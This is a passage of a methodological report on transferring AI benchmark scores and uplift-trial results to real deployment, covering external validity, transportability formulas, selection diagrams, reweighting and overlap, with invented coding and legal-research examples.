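# Carrying AI capability and uplift estimates from tests to real-world use

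## What AI tests and uplift studies measure, and what deployment asks

Uplift is the change that access to AI causes in what people achieve, or how fast they achieve it, compared with a stated alternative such as a search engine. Researchers estimate uplift in trials with volunteers, and they use standard tests called benchmarks to estimate what AI systems can do unaided. The people who rely on these results mostly want to apply them to people and settings that weren't tested. For example, a company deciding whether to release a model, or a forecaster of economic growth, cares about the public, the workforce or would-be attackers rather than the volunteers in a trial. Researchers in medicine and economics have long dealt with the same gap under the names external validity and transportability. The gap is wider for AI because the systems and the habits of the people who use them change every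 few months.

In software development, for example, the best models of early 2025 could resolve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, with no human help, according to METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial from the same period in which experienced developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI. Economists had predicted that the tasks would take 39% less time with AI, and machine-learning experts 38% less. Both results can be right, because a benchmark score and a trial estimate measure different things.

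### Scores and effects

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, usually an automatic one. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from twelve open-source Python projects. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains that the model receives a project's code from before a human fixed a fault, along with the report of the fault, and writes a patch. A program then checks that project tests that failed because of the fault now pass, and that others that already passed still do. The score is the share of problems on which all these tests pass. No developer takes part, so the score doesn't measure how long a developer would need to read, repair or discard the patch.

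Uplift studies measure people, and most are randomized trials. Chance decides which participants or tasks get AI, so the two groups differ only in whether they got it, apart from chance differences. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (Frattini, Torkar and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of reviewers who search code for defects. Each reviewer has two potential results, the number of defects they would find with AI, Y(1), and the number they would find without it, Y(0). Nobody can observe both for the same review, but random assignment lets researchers estimate the average difference, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], by comparing the two groups. This average difference is called the average treatment effect.

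Trials usually randomize access to an AI, and people with access may not use it. The developers in Becker and colleagues' trial, for example, could work without the AI whenever they expected no help from it. The measured effect is also always relative to what the comparison group had. Some studies give that group basic internet search and others give it a human expert, and the same AI will look more useful compared with search than with an expert.

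A made-up example shows how AI can get a respectable benchmark score and still slow a developer down. Suppose a developer takes 60 minutes to write a fix alone and 20 minutes to check an AI patch. If the patch is usable with probability p, and the developer starts over when it isn't, the expected time with AI is 20 + (1 − p) × 60 minutes, so AI saves time only if p is above one third. At p = 0.5, roughly the benchmark figure, the average is 50 minutes, 17% less than working alone. If only half of the patches that pass the tests are worth keeping, p falls to 0.25 and the average rises to 65 minutes, 8% more than working alone.

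The halving is realistic, even if the rest of the arithmetic above is not. METR had four maintainers, who decide what enters a project's code, review 296 AI-written patches for projects in the benchmark. After an adjustment for the maintainers' own inconsistency, they would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the automatic tests. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, so METR does not call this a limit on what they can do. The arithmetic also ignores that developers repair bad patches, so it cannot explain the 19%, but it shows that a score of 50% is compatible with positive or negative uplift.

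The average gain from AI can also depend on who takes part in a trial. Frattini and colleagues suppose that inexperienced reviewers gain more from AI than veterans, to whom its suggestions may be obvious. Experience would then be an effect modifier, a feature of people, tasks or settings on which the size of the effect depends. In an invented example where novices find six more defects with AI and veterans find one more, a trial with 80% novices would show an average gain of five defects. In a firm with 20% novices, the average gain would be two. The trial's result would be correct for its participants but two and a half times too high for the firm.

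Whether something counts as an effect modifier also depends on the units used to measure the effect. A uniform 20% time saving is six minutes on a half-hour task and 48 minutes on a four-hour one. Task length therefore modifies the effect in minutes but not the effect in percent.

### Internal, construct and external validity

Methodologists sort the ways such a result can mislead under three main headings. One is internal validity, which is whether access to AI caused the difference among these participants. AI trials have an unusual weakness here. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run such trials. One pointed out that a patient in a drug trial's control group probably cannot get the drug, whereas a volunteer with an internet connection can open a chatbot. If enough volunteers in the control group do so, the measured effect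 shrinks toward zero, however much the AI helps.

Construct validity is how well what researchers measured matches what they draw conclusions about. For example, passing the tests is used as a measure of resolving the issue, but the maintainers' verdicts showed that it was only a rough measure for the models METR studied.

External validity is whether a real effect in a study also occurs elsewhere. Even when nothing is wrong inside a trial, its result may not carry over to other settings. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had 96 Google engineers do one complex task and estimated that three AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. They warn against assuming that the figure holds for other tools or later dates.

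Strength under one heading does not make up for weakness under another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which offers 33 guidelines for such trials, describes a sound causal estimate on a badly chosen outcome as "a credible answer to the wrong question". It also objects to the word "uplift" because the word presupposes improvement. The objection is fair, as the developer trial illustrates, but the term is now established. It is best read neutrally, so that uplift can be negative.

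### Five differences between source and target

The source study is the benchmark or experiment that produced an estimate. The target setting is the people, tasks, AI system, outcome and conditions that the conclusion is about. The older definition of external validity is broader than the one in many textbooks, which often treat it as a matter of sampling people. Pearl and Bareinboim's *External Validity* (2015) quotes Campbell and Stanley, who asked in 1963 to which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect carries over. For AI, it helps to list tasks separately from people, because AI may help a developer with one bug and hinder the same developer on the next. The source and target can therefore differ in five respects, and a remedy for one difference is often useless for another.

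Paskov and colleagues' interviews are the best available guide to how these gaps arise in practice. In July and August 2025, the team interviewed 16 people, only one of whom worked at an AI company. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, six of them on biology, with a median of 110 participants per study. The interviews show which problems researchers run into, but do not measure how large the resulting errors are.

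Of the differences between a study and real-world use, statisticians know best how to handle those in people. Most of the studies recruited whoever was easy to reach. One interviewee used law students because practicing lawyers cost too much. Teams that study misuse recruit students or professionals in place of criminals, whose motives and resources differ. If researchers have recorded the relevant effect modifiers, they can give more weight to the kinds of people whom the study underrepresents. This requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the target must also occur in the source study. Skill with AI is hard to adjust for because no one can recruit today the practiced users of a few years from now. An interviewee expected a complete novice to show little uplift today and perhaps a good deal after six months of practice.

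Analysts can reweight tasks in a similar way, but only if the test includes enough of the relevant kind. Brand and Denain report that 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are bug fixes, and that annotators thought an experienced engineer could complete about 90% of them in under an hour. An analyst can reweight short fixes against slightly longer ones. But designing a new feature from a vague request hardly occurs in the benchmark, so measuring it requires building and running new tasks. Such gaps matter more in misuse research, because a study can examine only some of the routes to a harmful end. One of the interviewees stressed that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others.

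Reweighting participants can't correct for a difference in the AI system, since everybody in the source study used the old one. The system also includes more than the model. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it open files, run commands and try again. Brand and Denain cite scores for the same model, GPT-4o, of 23% with one scaffold and 33.2% with another. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page notes that scores rose significantly after an overhaul of scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026. Systems can also change during a study. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a publicly available model had begun to refuse more requests after an update. The remedy is to keep the version fixed and rerun the test when a new one arrives. This is easy for a benchmark, but a human trial requires a new group of participants, which is why so many uplift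 estimates are for models that people have stopped using.

Carrying an estimate from one outcome measure to another requires a sample scored on both. METR created one by having maintainers judge patches that automatic tests had already scored. Without such a sample, it may be unclear whether the estimate is too high or too low. Becker and colleagues note that several workplace studies count lines of code or submitted changes, and that AI can raise both counts without any more work being done, by making code wordier or splitting one job into several changes.

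The last factor is the surrounding conditions, such as how strict code review is, how serious a mistake would be, and whether colleagues can help. These are hard to adjust for because everyone in a given workplace shares them. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, analyze microcredit trials in six countries that differ in interest rates, loan sizes and promotion. Six countries give at most five independent comparisons, and the model has nine terms for local conditions, so at least four combinations of those terms remain unknown even if every country's result is known perfectly. More borrowers per country would make each country's estimate more precise but wouldn't add comparisons. A trial inside a single company provides no comparisons. Researchers can add sites or make an explicit assumption about how much each condition can matter.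 Such an assumption yields bounds, a range of possible effects rather than a single number.

An analyst therefore has to say which of the five may differ before choosing a method. Causal graphs called selection diagrams are designed to record this.

### Why the target has to come first

The question of whether the developer trial generalizes can't be answered without specifying a target population. *Variable selection when estimating effects in external target populations* points out, for epidemiology, that even a perfect random sample of one population is not a random sample of any other. Some epidemiologists therefore use the term "target validity", which *Standardizing to specific target populations in distributed networks and multisite pharmacoepidemiologic studies* describes as internal validity in the study together with external validity for a given target.

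A small example from Boyarsky and colleagues shows this mathematically. Their version is abstract, and the workplaces here are added as an illustration. Suppose the effect of AI depends on how strict review is and how much training staff have, and that the contributions of these two conditions add up. One trial takes place in a workplace with no review or training. A second takes place in a workplace with one unit of each and finds an effect 1.2 higher. Together, the trials show that the two contributions sum to 1.2, but not how much comes from each.

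In a workplace with two units each of review strictness and training, the effect must be 2.4 above the first trial's. In a workplace with strict review and no training, the two trials are consistent with any effect. Strictness might contribute 1.2 and training nothing, or strictness might contribute −5 and training 6.2. Assuming that each contribution lies between −1 and 1 narrows the effect to between 0.2 and 1 above the first trial's.

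The target of an estimate also includes a date. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that people fail to distinguish how well users perform with an AI now from how well they would perform some years after its release, when they have become much better at using it. A trial measures current performance, but safety decisions often depend on later performance. Repeating the trial later does not always solve this problem. METR (2026) considers its own follow-up estimate unreliable, partly because some developers no longer want to work without AI.

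For misuse, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and argues that uplift is not well defined until someone describes a risk scenario, including an actor with particular motives and resources. The scenario then determines what to measure. That seems right, and if so, a study that reports "no uplift" without a scenario gives no reassurance about any particular risk.

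Under the 2026 guidelines, a well-scoped claim should name the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change with its confidence interval, the human outcome, the comparison and the period, and should say where further evidence becomes necessary. The guidelines do not yet include a test of whether following them improves research, but they can already be used to screen claims. The developer trial found that, for 16 experienced developers doing 246 tasks in projects they knew well, permission to use the AI tools of February to June 2025 lengthened completion time by 19% compared with no generative AI. That claim fits the guidelines, but the broader claim that AI slows programmers down does not, and Becker and colleagues never made it. They say that later models may speed up developers in the same setting.

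Extending a claim takes much more work than stating its scope. To apply a result to new people or tasks, researchers need to know how the effect varies, and according to the guidelines, testing for such variation requires about four times the sample needed to test for the average effect. Few studies have samples close to that size. By a standard power calculation, a trial with Paskov and colleagues' median of 110 participants, split evenly into two groups, would detect an average effect of 0.4 standard deviations only a little more than half the time at the usual 5% significance level. With a trial of that size, researchers may be unable to establish that AI made a difference to their own volunteers, and they will rarely learn for whom the difference was larger.

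## When a causal result can be carried to a new setting

Suppose a trial has shown how AI changed developers' speed and which developers gained most. A company with different developers can sometimes calculate its own effect from those results, but not always. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory for determining whether such a calculation is possible. They write in *External Validity* that earlier methodologists had mostly listed threats to external validity and had rarely stated the assumptions that would justify a transfer. In their standard problem, researchers have an experiment in one setting, the source, but can only observe another, the target. They want to know whether the data from both settings determine the effect in the target. Pearl and Bareinboim's examples are medical, so the AI examples here are illustrations with invented numbers.

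### Marking what may differ

The theory starts from a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. For a coding trial, let X be access to AI, Y the time a task takes and Z the developer's familiarity with the codebase. Arrows run from X to Y and from Z to Y. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value from its causes and from background factors that the graph omits. Leaving out an arrow amounts to claiming that one variable has no direct effect on another. This graph has no arrow from Z to X, which means that familiarity does not influence who gets AI. That is true by design in a randomized trial but probably false in a workplace.

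P(y|do(x)) is the distribution of times if researchers set everyone's level of access to x, as a randomized trial does. P(y|x) is the distribution among people who happen to have that access, and they may differ from everyone else in other ways. An asterisk marks the target, so the company wants to know P*(y|do(x)) with AI and without it. The effect is the difference between the two average times.

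The analyst turns the graph into a selection diagram by adding selection nodes, written S, each with an arrow into a variable whose mechanism or background factors might differ between source and target. If the company's developers know their code better than the trial's participants did, an S node points to Z. Omitting a node requires a stronger assumption than adding one. With no arrow from S to Y, the analyst assumes that the same causes, including familiarity and AI access, produce the same times in both settings. An analyst who knows nothing about how the two settings are related has to attach a node to every variable, and then the trial contributes nothing to the estimate for the target.

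Whether a result carries over depends on whether any path still connects S to Y once the analyst holds certain measured variables fixed. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables S-admissible if, together with X, it blocks every path between S and Y after the analyst deletes all arrows into X. The analyst deletes these arrows because randomization cuts X off from its usual causes. A set blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path from which an arrow leads onward, as Z does in S → Z → Y. It also blocks a path if two arrows on the path meet head to head at a variable and the set contains neither that variable nor any of its effects.

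Holding familiarity (Z) fixed can cause trouble when an unmeasured factor, such as general skill, affects both familiarity and completion time (Y). The path S → Z ← skill → Y has a collision at Z, so holding Z fixed opens it. If the company puts its best people on unfamiliar code and the trial put its best people on familiar code, developers with equal familiarity will differ in skill between the two settings, and AI may help them to different degrees.

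A difference between settings that affects only X, whether developers use AI, doesn't stop the result from carrying over. The company's developers may be slower to take up AI when left to choose, but the trial assigned AI use at random, so its estimate doesn't depend on how developers make that choice. Differences in who volunteers for the trial are a separate problem.

### Three transport formulas

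If familiarity is S-admissible and AI access does not change it, the effect in the company follows from reweighting the trial's results:

P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

The trial supplies P(y|do(x), z), the times at each level of familiarity, and the company supplies P*(z), the share of its tasks at each level. The formula also needs overlap, meaning that the trial must include every level of familiarity found among the company's tasks. The participants in Becker and colleagues' trial all worked on projects they knew well, so that trial has no results for newcomers to reweight.

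The same formula works when the modifier is a feature of the task. Suppose AI reduces working time by 40% on new code and adds 10% on mature code. In a study where 70% of the work is new code, the average saving is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 10 = 25%. In a workplace where 20% is new code, the average saving is 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 10 = 0%. These percentages of work have to be measured in working time without AI, because counting tasks instead would give the wrong average if mature code takes longer.

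The workplace can do this calculation only if the study reported results for the two kinds of code separately. An average saving of 25% could equally come from a 25% saving on each kind, and then the workplace would save 25% too. When there are many modifiers and few participants, estimating the weighted average is itself a statistical problem.

Reweighting can also introduce an error where there was none. Suppose AI saves novices 30% of their time and veterans 10%, and that both the trial and the company have equal numbers of each, who work equally fast without AI. Nobody recorded experience, but everybody recorded job titles. In the trial, only the veterans are called "senior". The company gives half of its novices the title as well, so 75% of its developers are senior, compared with 50% in the trial. An analyst who reweights by title gets 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 15%. The right answer is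 the trial's own 20%, because titles have no influence on how much AI helps, and the mix of experience is the same in both places. In this diagram S points only at the title, and the effect carries over unchanged:

P*(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x))

The correct estimate depends on why the titles differ. If the company used titles as the trial did and had 75% veterans, 15% would be correct. We can't tell from the counts of titles whether that is the case, which is why Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability "a causal, not statistical notion" in *External Validity*.

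A different formula applies when the settings differ in something that AI access itself changes, such as how people use the tool once they have it:

P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z|x)

Here Z is the style of use, and P*(z|x) is the share of each style among people in the target with access x. Suppose tasks take 60 minutes without AI. With AI, they take 40 minutes for developers who check each suggestion and 70 for those who accept suggestions without checking. If 80% of the trial's participants check, the average with AI is 46 minutes, a saving of 14 minutes. According to the company's logs, only 40% of its AI users check, so the average there would be 58 minutes, a saving of 2 minutes.

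This calculation needs more assumptions than reweighting by familiarity does. A given style of use has to lead to the same task times in both settings. The company's current users also have to be a fair guide to how their colleagues would use the AI, and early adopters probably aren't. According to *External Validity*, a second experiment that measures only Z in the target can remove the need for this second assumption. The company could hand out licenses by lottery and log how people use the AI, without timing any tasks.

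Unmeasured skill is a harder problem. The lottery wouldn't solve it, because participants in a randomized trial still choose their own style of use. If good developers both check more and finish faster, the path S → Z ← skill → Y appears again, and the formula is no longer valid.

### An algorithm for every diagram

More complicated diagrams need formulas that combine several such steps. In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) gave a procedure that determines whether a formula exists for any given diagram. It splits the target effect into smaller factors and checks whether each can be taken unchanged from the source experiment or determined from observations in the target. They proved that if any factor fails both checks, no formula exists for that diagram. This guarantee applies to a diagram the analyst has already drawn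 and assumes nothing about the shape of the relationships. An analyst willing to assume more, for example that the effects of AI and familiarity are additive, can carry more results over.

Later work covers several sources at once. In an example from *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), one source supplies observations and another experiments, and neither has to reproduce the whole target. For AI, a workplace survey might show how people use the tool, and a small trial might measure how long tasks take with each style of use. The mathematics here may be slightly less secure. *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) notes an apparent problem in one lemma behind the multi-source algorithm, though it still lists the algorithm as complete.

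Combining sources in this way differs from ordinary meta-analysis, which takes a weighted average of whole studies. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) described that practice as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". The criticism applies to any average of uplift studies that used different models and participants, unless someone has specified which target the average is meant to describe.

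### When the outcome itself follows different rules

In all three formulas, S points to a variable other than Y. When S points directly to Y, no measured variable lies between them to block the path, so the trial's times no longer apply. This is common with AI, because a new model, stricter code review, or a different definition of "finished" changes how access turns into finished work.

Bareinboim and Pearl use a small example to prove that the effect can then be impossible to recover. With AI labels added, the example supposes that half of all tasks are type A and half are type B, but nobody records the type. Developers at the company use AI only on type A, and every task succeeds. The question is whether every task would still succeed if they used AI for everything. Nobody at the company has tried AI on type B. The trial's participants have, but success follows a different rule in the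 trial than at the company. Bareinboim and Pearl construct two models that agree on every experiment and observation in the trial setting and on every observation at the company. If developers used AI for everything, half of all tasks would succeed in one model, because AI fails on the company's type-B tasks, while all tasks would succeed in the other. Running a larger trial or collecting longer logs would not help determine which model is correct.

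This result depends on the unrecorded type. If nothing unmeasured influenced both AI use and task success, the company could compare its tasks done with and without AI and would not need the trial. But that comparison is impossible before a model's release, when the target has no users to observe.

Sometimes the analyst can find out which difference between the settings S represents. For example, if the settings differ in how strict code review is, the analyst can add strictness to the graph as a variable, with S pointing at it instead of at Y. This helps only if the study included teams with different levels of strictness.

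### Bounds where no formula exists

In both of Bareinboim and Pearl's models, at least half of the tasks succeed with AI, because the company's developers already use it successfully on half of them. So the data limit the success rate to between 50% and 100%. Partial transportability is the study of such limits. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2024) defines it as finding a worst-case bound on a target quantity that holds in every model compatible with the source data and the selection diagram.

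Jalaldoust and colleagues study the error of predictive systems, not the effect of treatments, but one of their constructed examples is a useful warning about test scores. A classifier is wrong 1% and 4% of the time in two source settings and 49% of the time in the target. It relies partly on a feature that tracks a hidden factor closely in the sources and not at all in the target. A second classifier, which uses only the direct causes of the answer, is wrong 20% of the time in all three settings, so it does much worse in testing but much better in the target. They stress that more source data cannot remove this kind of uncertainty.

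The same is true of uplift. Suppose a workplace spends 20% of its time on new code, 50% on mature code and 30% on a kind of work that the study left out. If AI saves 40% of the time on new code and adds 10% on mature code, as before, the net saving from both is 0.2 × 40 − 0.5 × 10 = 3% of total time. If the analyst assumes that AI's effect on the remaining work is between a 20% increase and a 40% reduction in time, the overall effect is between a 3% increase and a 15% reduction. Without such an assumption, the possible loss has no limit, since AI can slow work by any amount. The range is too wide to show whether AI helps, so the company should test the work that the study left out.

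Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, calculate intervals for effects that no formula can carry over, and for targets with no data. The analyst declares how far the mechanisms may have shifted, and the interval covers every target within that limit. They tested the method on data about tree cover and dissolved oxygen in city streams, with one creek as the target. Fitting observations from the creek gave a limit of 0.2, but the actual shift was about 1.2, and the sharper of their two intervals missed the reference value at all four levels of tree cover. It covered all four values once they raised the limit to 2. The interval is therefore reliable only if the declared limit is large enough. The method also requires linear relationships and a known graph.

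Sometimes the source and target record different things. A trial may measure minutes per task while a company counts the changes it ships each quarter. Selection diagrams can't represent this, because both settings have to share one graph. Causal abstraction, the theory behind Felekis and colleagues' method, relates models with different variables. It requires that intervening in a detailed model and then summarizing the result give the same answer as summarizing first and then intervening. But their method assumes that source and target share the same variables, so it can't relate minutes to shipped changes. *Operationalising Relative Causal Knowledge* (2026) describes research on passing causal knowledge between local models that have a common abstraction, but itself addresses the earlier question of whether reports from the separate models are enough to determine the structure that such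 an abstraction needs.

### The objection that nobody knows the diagram

All these results assume that researchers know the causal diagram, and critics say they don't. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in 2018 that randomized trials get much of their credibility from not requiring researchers to know the causal structure, but that this advantage disappears when someone applies the result elsewhere. Some transportability researchers agree. Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou write in *Transportability Without Graphs* (2026) that the necessary knowledge of the diagram "rarely holds in practice".

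Pearl and Bareinboim concede in *External Validity* that a selection diagram requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal graph. But they argue that any justified transfer needs this knowledge, and that a diagram at least makes the assumptions visible. They complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A manager who applies a trial's 25% saving directly to another firm assumes that no difference between the trial setting and that firm matters for the effect, even if nobody has drawn a diagram.

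A clearly drawn diagram can still be wrong, and as the job titles showed, the data may not reveal the mistake. But the diagram makes disagreements easier to locate. Two managers may disagree about whether the 19% slowdown in Becker and colleagues' trial applies to their company. If they disagree because of how well their developers know the code, they can measure that. If they disagree because models are now newer, S points at Y in the diagram, and they probably need a new trial.

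Lelova and colleagues try to avoid the problem with a statistical method that searches for S-admissible sets, using observations from the target setting and an experiment from elsewhere. Because the method needs observations from the target setting, it helps little with a model that nobody there has used yet.

### Sound steps that don't form a sound chain

Even a correct transport formula covers only one step of most arguments about AI. A firm that wants to buy an AI product may reason from a benchmark score to the quality of the product's drafts, and from there to the quality of the work after human review. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that each step can be well supported while the whole argument is not. Reynolds writes this non-composition principle as

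Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

where Warr(C) means that there is enough evidence for inference C, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means making inference C₁ and then C₂.

Reynolds's main illustration comes from legal research. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions that come with the relevant texts, and in a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an AI research tool. These results don't establish that the reviewed memos are reliable, because the benchmark provided the texts and so never tested the search, and the review study counted only invented citations. If the tool also fails to find a controlling case, a precedent that the memo must take into account, for 20% of requests, then a fifth of the final memos are defective even though both results are true.

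Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a preregistered evaluation by Magesh and colleagues (2025) in which tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Reynolds proposes an audit to find such gaps. It describes the start and end of every inference by five features: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Two inferences connect only if the end of one matches the start of the next on all five, or separate evidence bridges the difference. In the legal illustration, the outcome changes from correct answers to invented citations, and the object changes from a model to a tool with a search function.

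A chain can fail even when all five features match. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the defects in its drafts and F the defects left after review. Then

P(F|B) = Σ_d P(F|D = d, B) P(D = d|B)

A typical review study estimates only P(F|D), which is a safe substitute if review works equally well for high-scoring and low-scoring systems. Suppose instead that a low-scoring system produces 90 defects, mostly invented citations, and reviewers catch 86. A high-scoring system produces ten, mostly missing cases, and reviewers catch four. The overall catch rate is 90%, which would leave one defect in the high-scoring system's work, when there are actually six. These numbers are invented, but Reynolds describes the same pattern. The type of defect is an effect modifier, and averaging the catch rate across types hides the difference.

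Reynolds works through an audit for an imaginary employment-law group in Ontario that is considering such a tool. The group fixes one version of the product and tests it on 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about reasonable notice of dismissal. Two lawyers list the controlling authorities before seeing any output, and scorers count defective memos before and after review. The group also repeats the test with irrelevant cases near the top of the search results. It decides in advance to accept a use only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the final defect rate is below 3% and no untraceable citation survives review, and to reject it if the lower bound is above 3% or such a citation survives. Reynolds invented the results to illustrate the audit, so they are not evidence about any real product.

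| Requests and search conditions | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | 95% bound on final defect rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clauses, ordinary search | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | at most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clauses, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | at most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary search | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | at least 5.90% | Defeated |
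| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | at least 8.41% | Defeated |
| Any later version of the product | no data | no data | none | Unresolved |

The firm now has grounds to use the tool for termination clauses, with review, until the product changes. It hasn't learned whether the benchmark predicts legal work. The firm tested only one product, so the benchmark score is the same for all 400 requests and can't be used to explain why some failed. In Reynolds's terms, the local test has replaced the benchmark as evidence without confirming it. To test the benchmark, the firm would need to run several products on the same requests.

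Reynolds admits that existing theories of test validity can already accommodate the principle, and presents the audit as a practical way to apply it. Much depends on what developers publish. In one dataset Reynolds cites, researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 pairings of models and benchmarks, the median change in the average score was less than one percentage point, but the median change on individual questions was nearly seven points. A law firm that saw only the average scores could easily conclude that irrelevant text hardly affects the answers.

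## Reweighting results to match deployment

A selection diagram can show that reweighting a trial's results would give the effect in the target setting, but the calculation usually has to rely on a small trial and an imperfect description of the target. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2023) describes methods that weight the study's cases, model their outcomes, or do both. Most of these methods correct only for differences in the mix of cases, so they assume that the AI system and the way it is graded are the same in the study and the target setting.

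### Weighting, modelling and doubly robust estimates

In the earlier coding example, AI cut working time by 40% on new code and increased it by 10% on mature code. New code made up 70% of the study's work but only 20% of the workplace's. Suppose the study had 100 tasks that would all take equally long without AI. The analyst weights each task by dividing its category's share of the workplace's work by that category's share of the study's work. The weights are 0.2/0.7 = 0.29 for new code and 0.8/0.3 = 2.67 for mature code. The 70 new-code tasks now count as 20 and the 30 mature-code tasks as 80, so the average time saving drops from 25% to 0%.

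When only a few categories matter, the earlier transport formula can be calculated using the study's average for each category instead of individual records. Statisticians call this poststratification. It becomes unreliable as the number of categories grows. Five yes-or-no features make 32 groups, so a trial with 110 participants, the median in Paskov and colleagues' interviews, would average fewer than two people with AI and fewer than two without it in each group. Merging groups avoids empty ones, but a merged group may contain people whom AI helps to very different degrees.

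With many features, analysts usually estimate the weights with a model. They pool the study's cases with a sample from the target and estimate π, the probability that a case with given features came from the study. Each study case gets the weight (1 − π)/π. In a pool of 100 study tasks and 100 workplace tasks, 70 of the study tasks and 20 of the workplace tasks are new-code tasks, so π for new-code tasks is 70/90 and their weight is 20/70 = 0.29, as before. This method requires individual records from both the study and the target, or at least the joint distribution of the features in each. It fails if the model for π is wrong, and a few cases with a very small π can dominate the result.

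Analysts sometimes cap the largest weights to prevent this, but a cap changes which workplace the estimate describes. With a cap of 2, the 30 mature-code tasks count as 60 instead of 80, and the estimated saving is 2.5%, which is correct for a workplace with 25% new code instead of 20%.

Degtiar and Rose consider it worse to leave an effect modifier out of the reweighting than to include an unnecessary feature, which mostly makes the estimate less precise. But reweighting by a label that the two settings use differently, like the job titles in the earlier example, can bias the estimate.

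In outcome modelling, the analyst instead fits a model to the study's results to predict how long a task takes with and without AI. The analyst then uses the model to predict both times for every task in a sample from the target and averages the differences. This is often more precise than weighting. But the model must let the effect of AI vary with every modifier, and its predictions are extrapolations where the target has cases unlike any in the study.

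Suppose AI cuts task time by 30% for developers with one year's experience of a codebase and by 20% for those with two years'. A straight line through these points predicts that AI adds 40% to task time for a developer with eight years' experience. A curve on which the saving falls by ten percentage points with each doubling of experience fits the same points but predicts no effect. The usual confidence interval for either prediction assumes that the chosen shape is correct, so it can be narrow and still miss the true effect.

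Doubly robust methods combine a model m(x), which predicts the outcome from a case's features x, with the weights:

target average ≈ average of m(x) over the target + weighted average of (Y − m(x)) over the study

The second term uses the model's prediction errors on the study tasks to correct the first. Nobody observes the saving on a single task, so in practice the analyst makes this calculation separately for times with AI and times without. For simplicity, this example uses average savings. Suppose a poor model ignores the kind of code and predicts a 25% saving everywhere. Its errors are +15 points on new code and −35 on mature code. With the correct weights, they average 0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 35 = −25 points, which corrects the estimate to 0%. If instead the model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average zero for each kind of code, so the wrong weights don't change the estimate.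 If both are wrong, for example because the analyst uses the poor model and weights every study task equally, the estimate stays at 25%.

In large samples, then, the estimate can still be accurate if one of the two models is wrong. But neither model can correct for an effect modifier that nobody recorded, because both use the same features. Even in medicine, users of these methods seldom examine the assumption that every effect modifier was recorded. *Use of transportability methods for real-world evidence generation*, a review of health research published up to July 2023, found only six studies that had carried an effect to a real-world population. Five of the six used weighting, and only one of the six assessed whether all the assumptions were likely to hold.

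### Overlap and effective sample size

Reweighting costs precision, because the estimate comes to depend mostly on a minority of the cases. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the coding example, the weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to about 219, so the 100 tasks give about as much information as 46 equally weighted ones. The confidence interval is about one and a half times as wide as it would be with equal weights, assuming that results vary equally within both kinds of code. If only five of the study's 100 tasks had involved mature code, each of those five would have a weight of 16, and the effective sample size would be about eight.

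If none of the tested tasks had involved mature code, the weight for mature code would be 0.8 divided by zero. There would be no mature-code results to reweight, even after testing 10,000 more tasks on new code. Reweighting therefore requires overlap. An outcome model would still produce an estimate for mature code, but it would come from the model's assumed shape.

Degtiar and Rose describe Elizabeth Tipton's index for checking overlap. The analyst sorts cases into bins by π, multiplies the study's share of each bin by the target's share, takes the square root of each product and adds up the results. If the shares match in every bin, the score is 1. A score above 0.9 suggests that results generalize well, and a score below 0.5 suggests that generalizing will be very hard. The coding example scores √(0.7 × 0.2) + √(0.3 × 0.8) = 0.86.

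The index doesn't measure how much the missing cases matter. The earlier workplace with 20% new code, 50% mature code and 30% untested work would score 0.76, even though the study couldn't show whether AI would save time there. An analyst can instead report a saving of 4.3% for only the 70% of work that resembles the study's.

### Applying the weights to benchmarks

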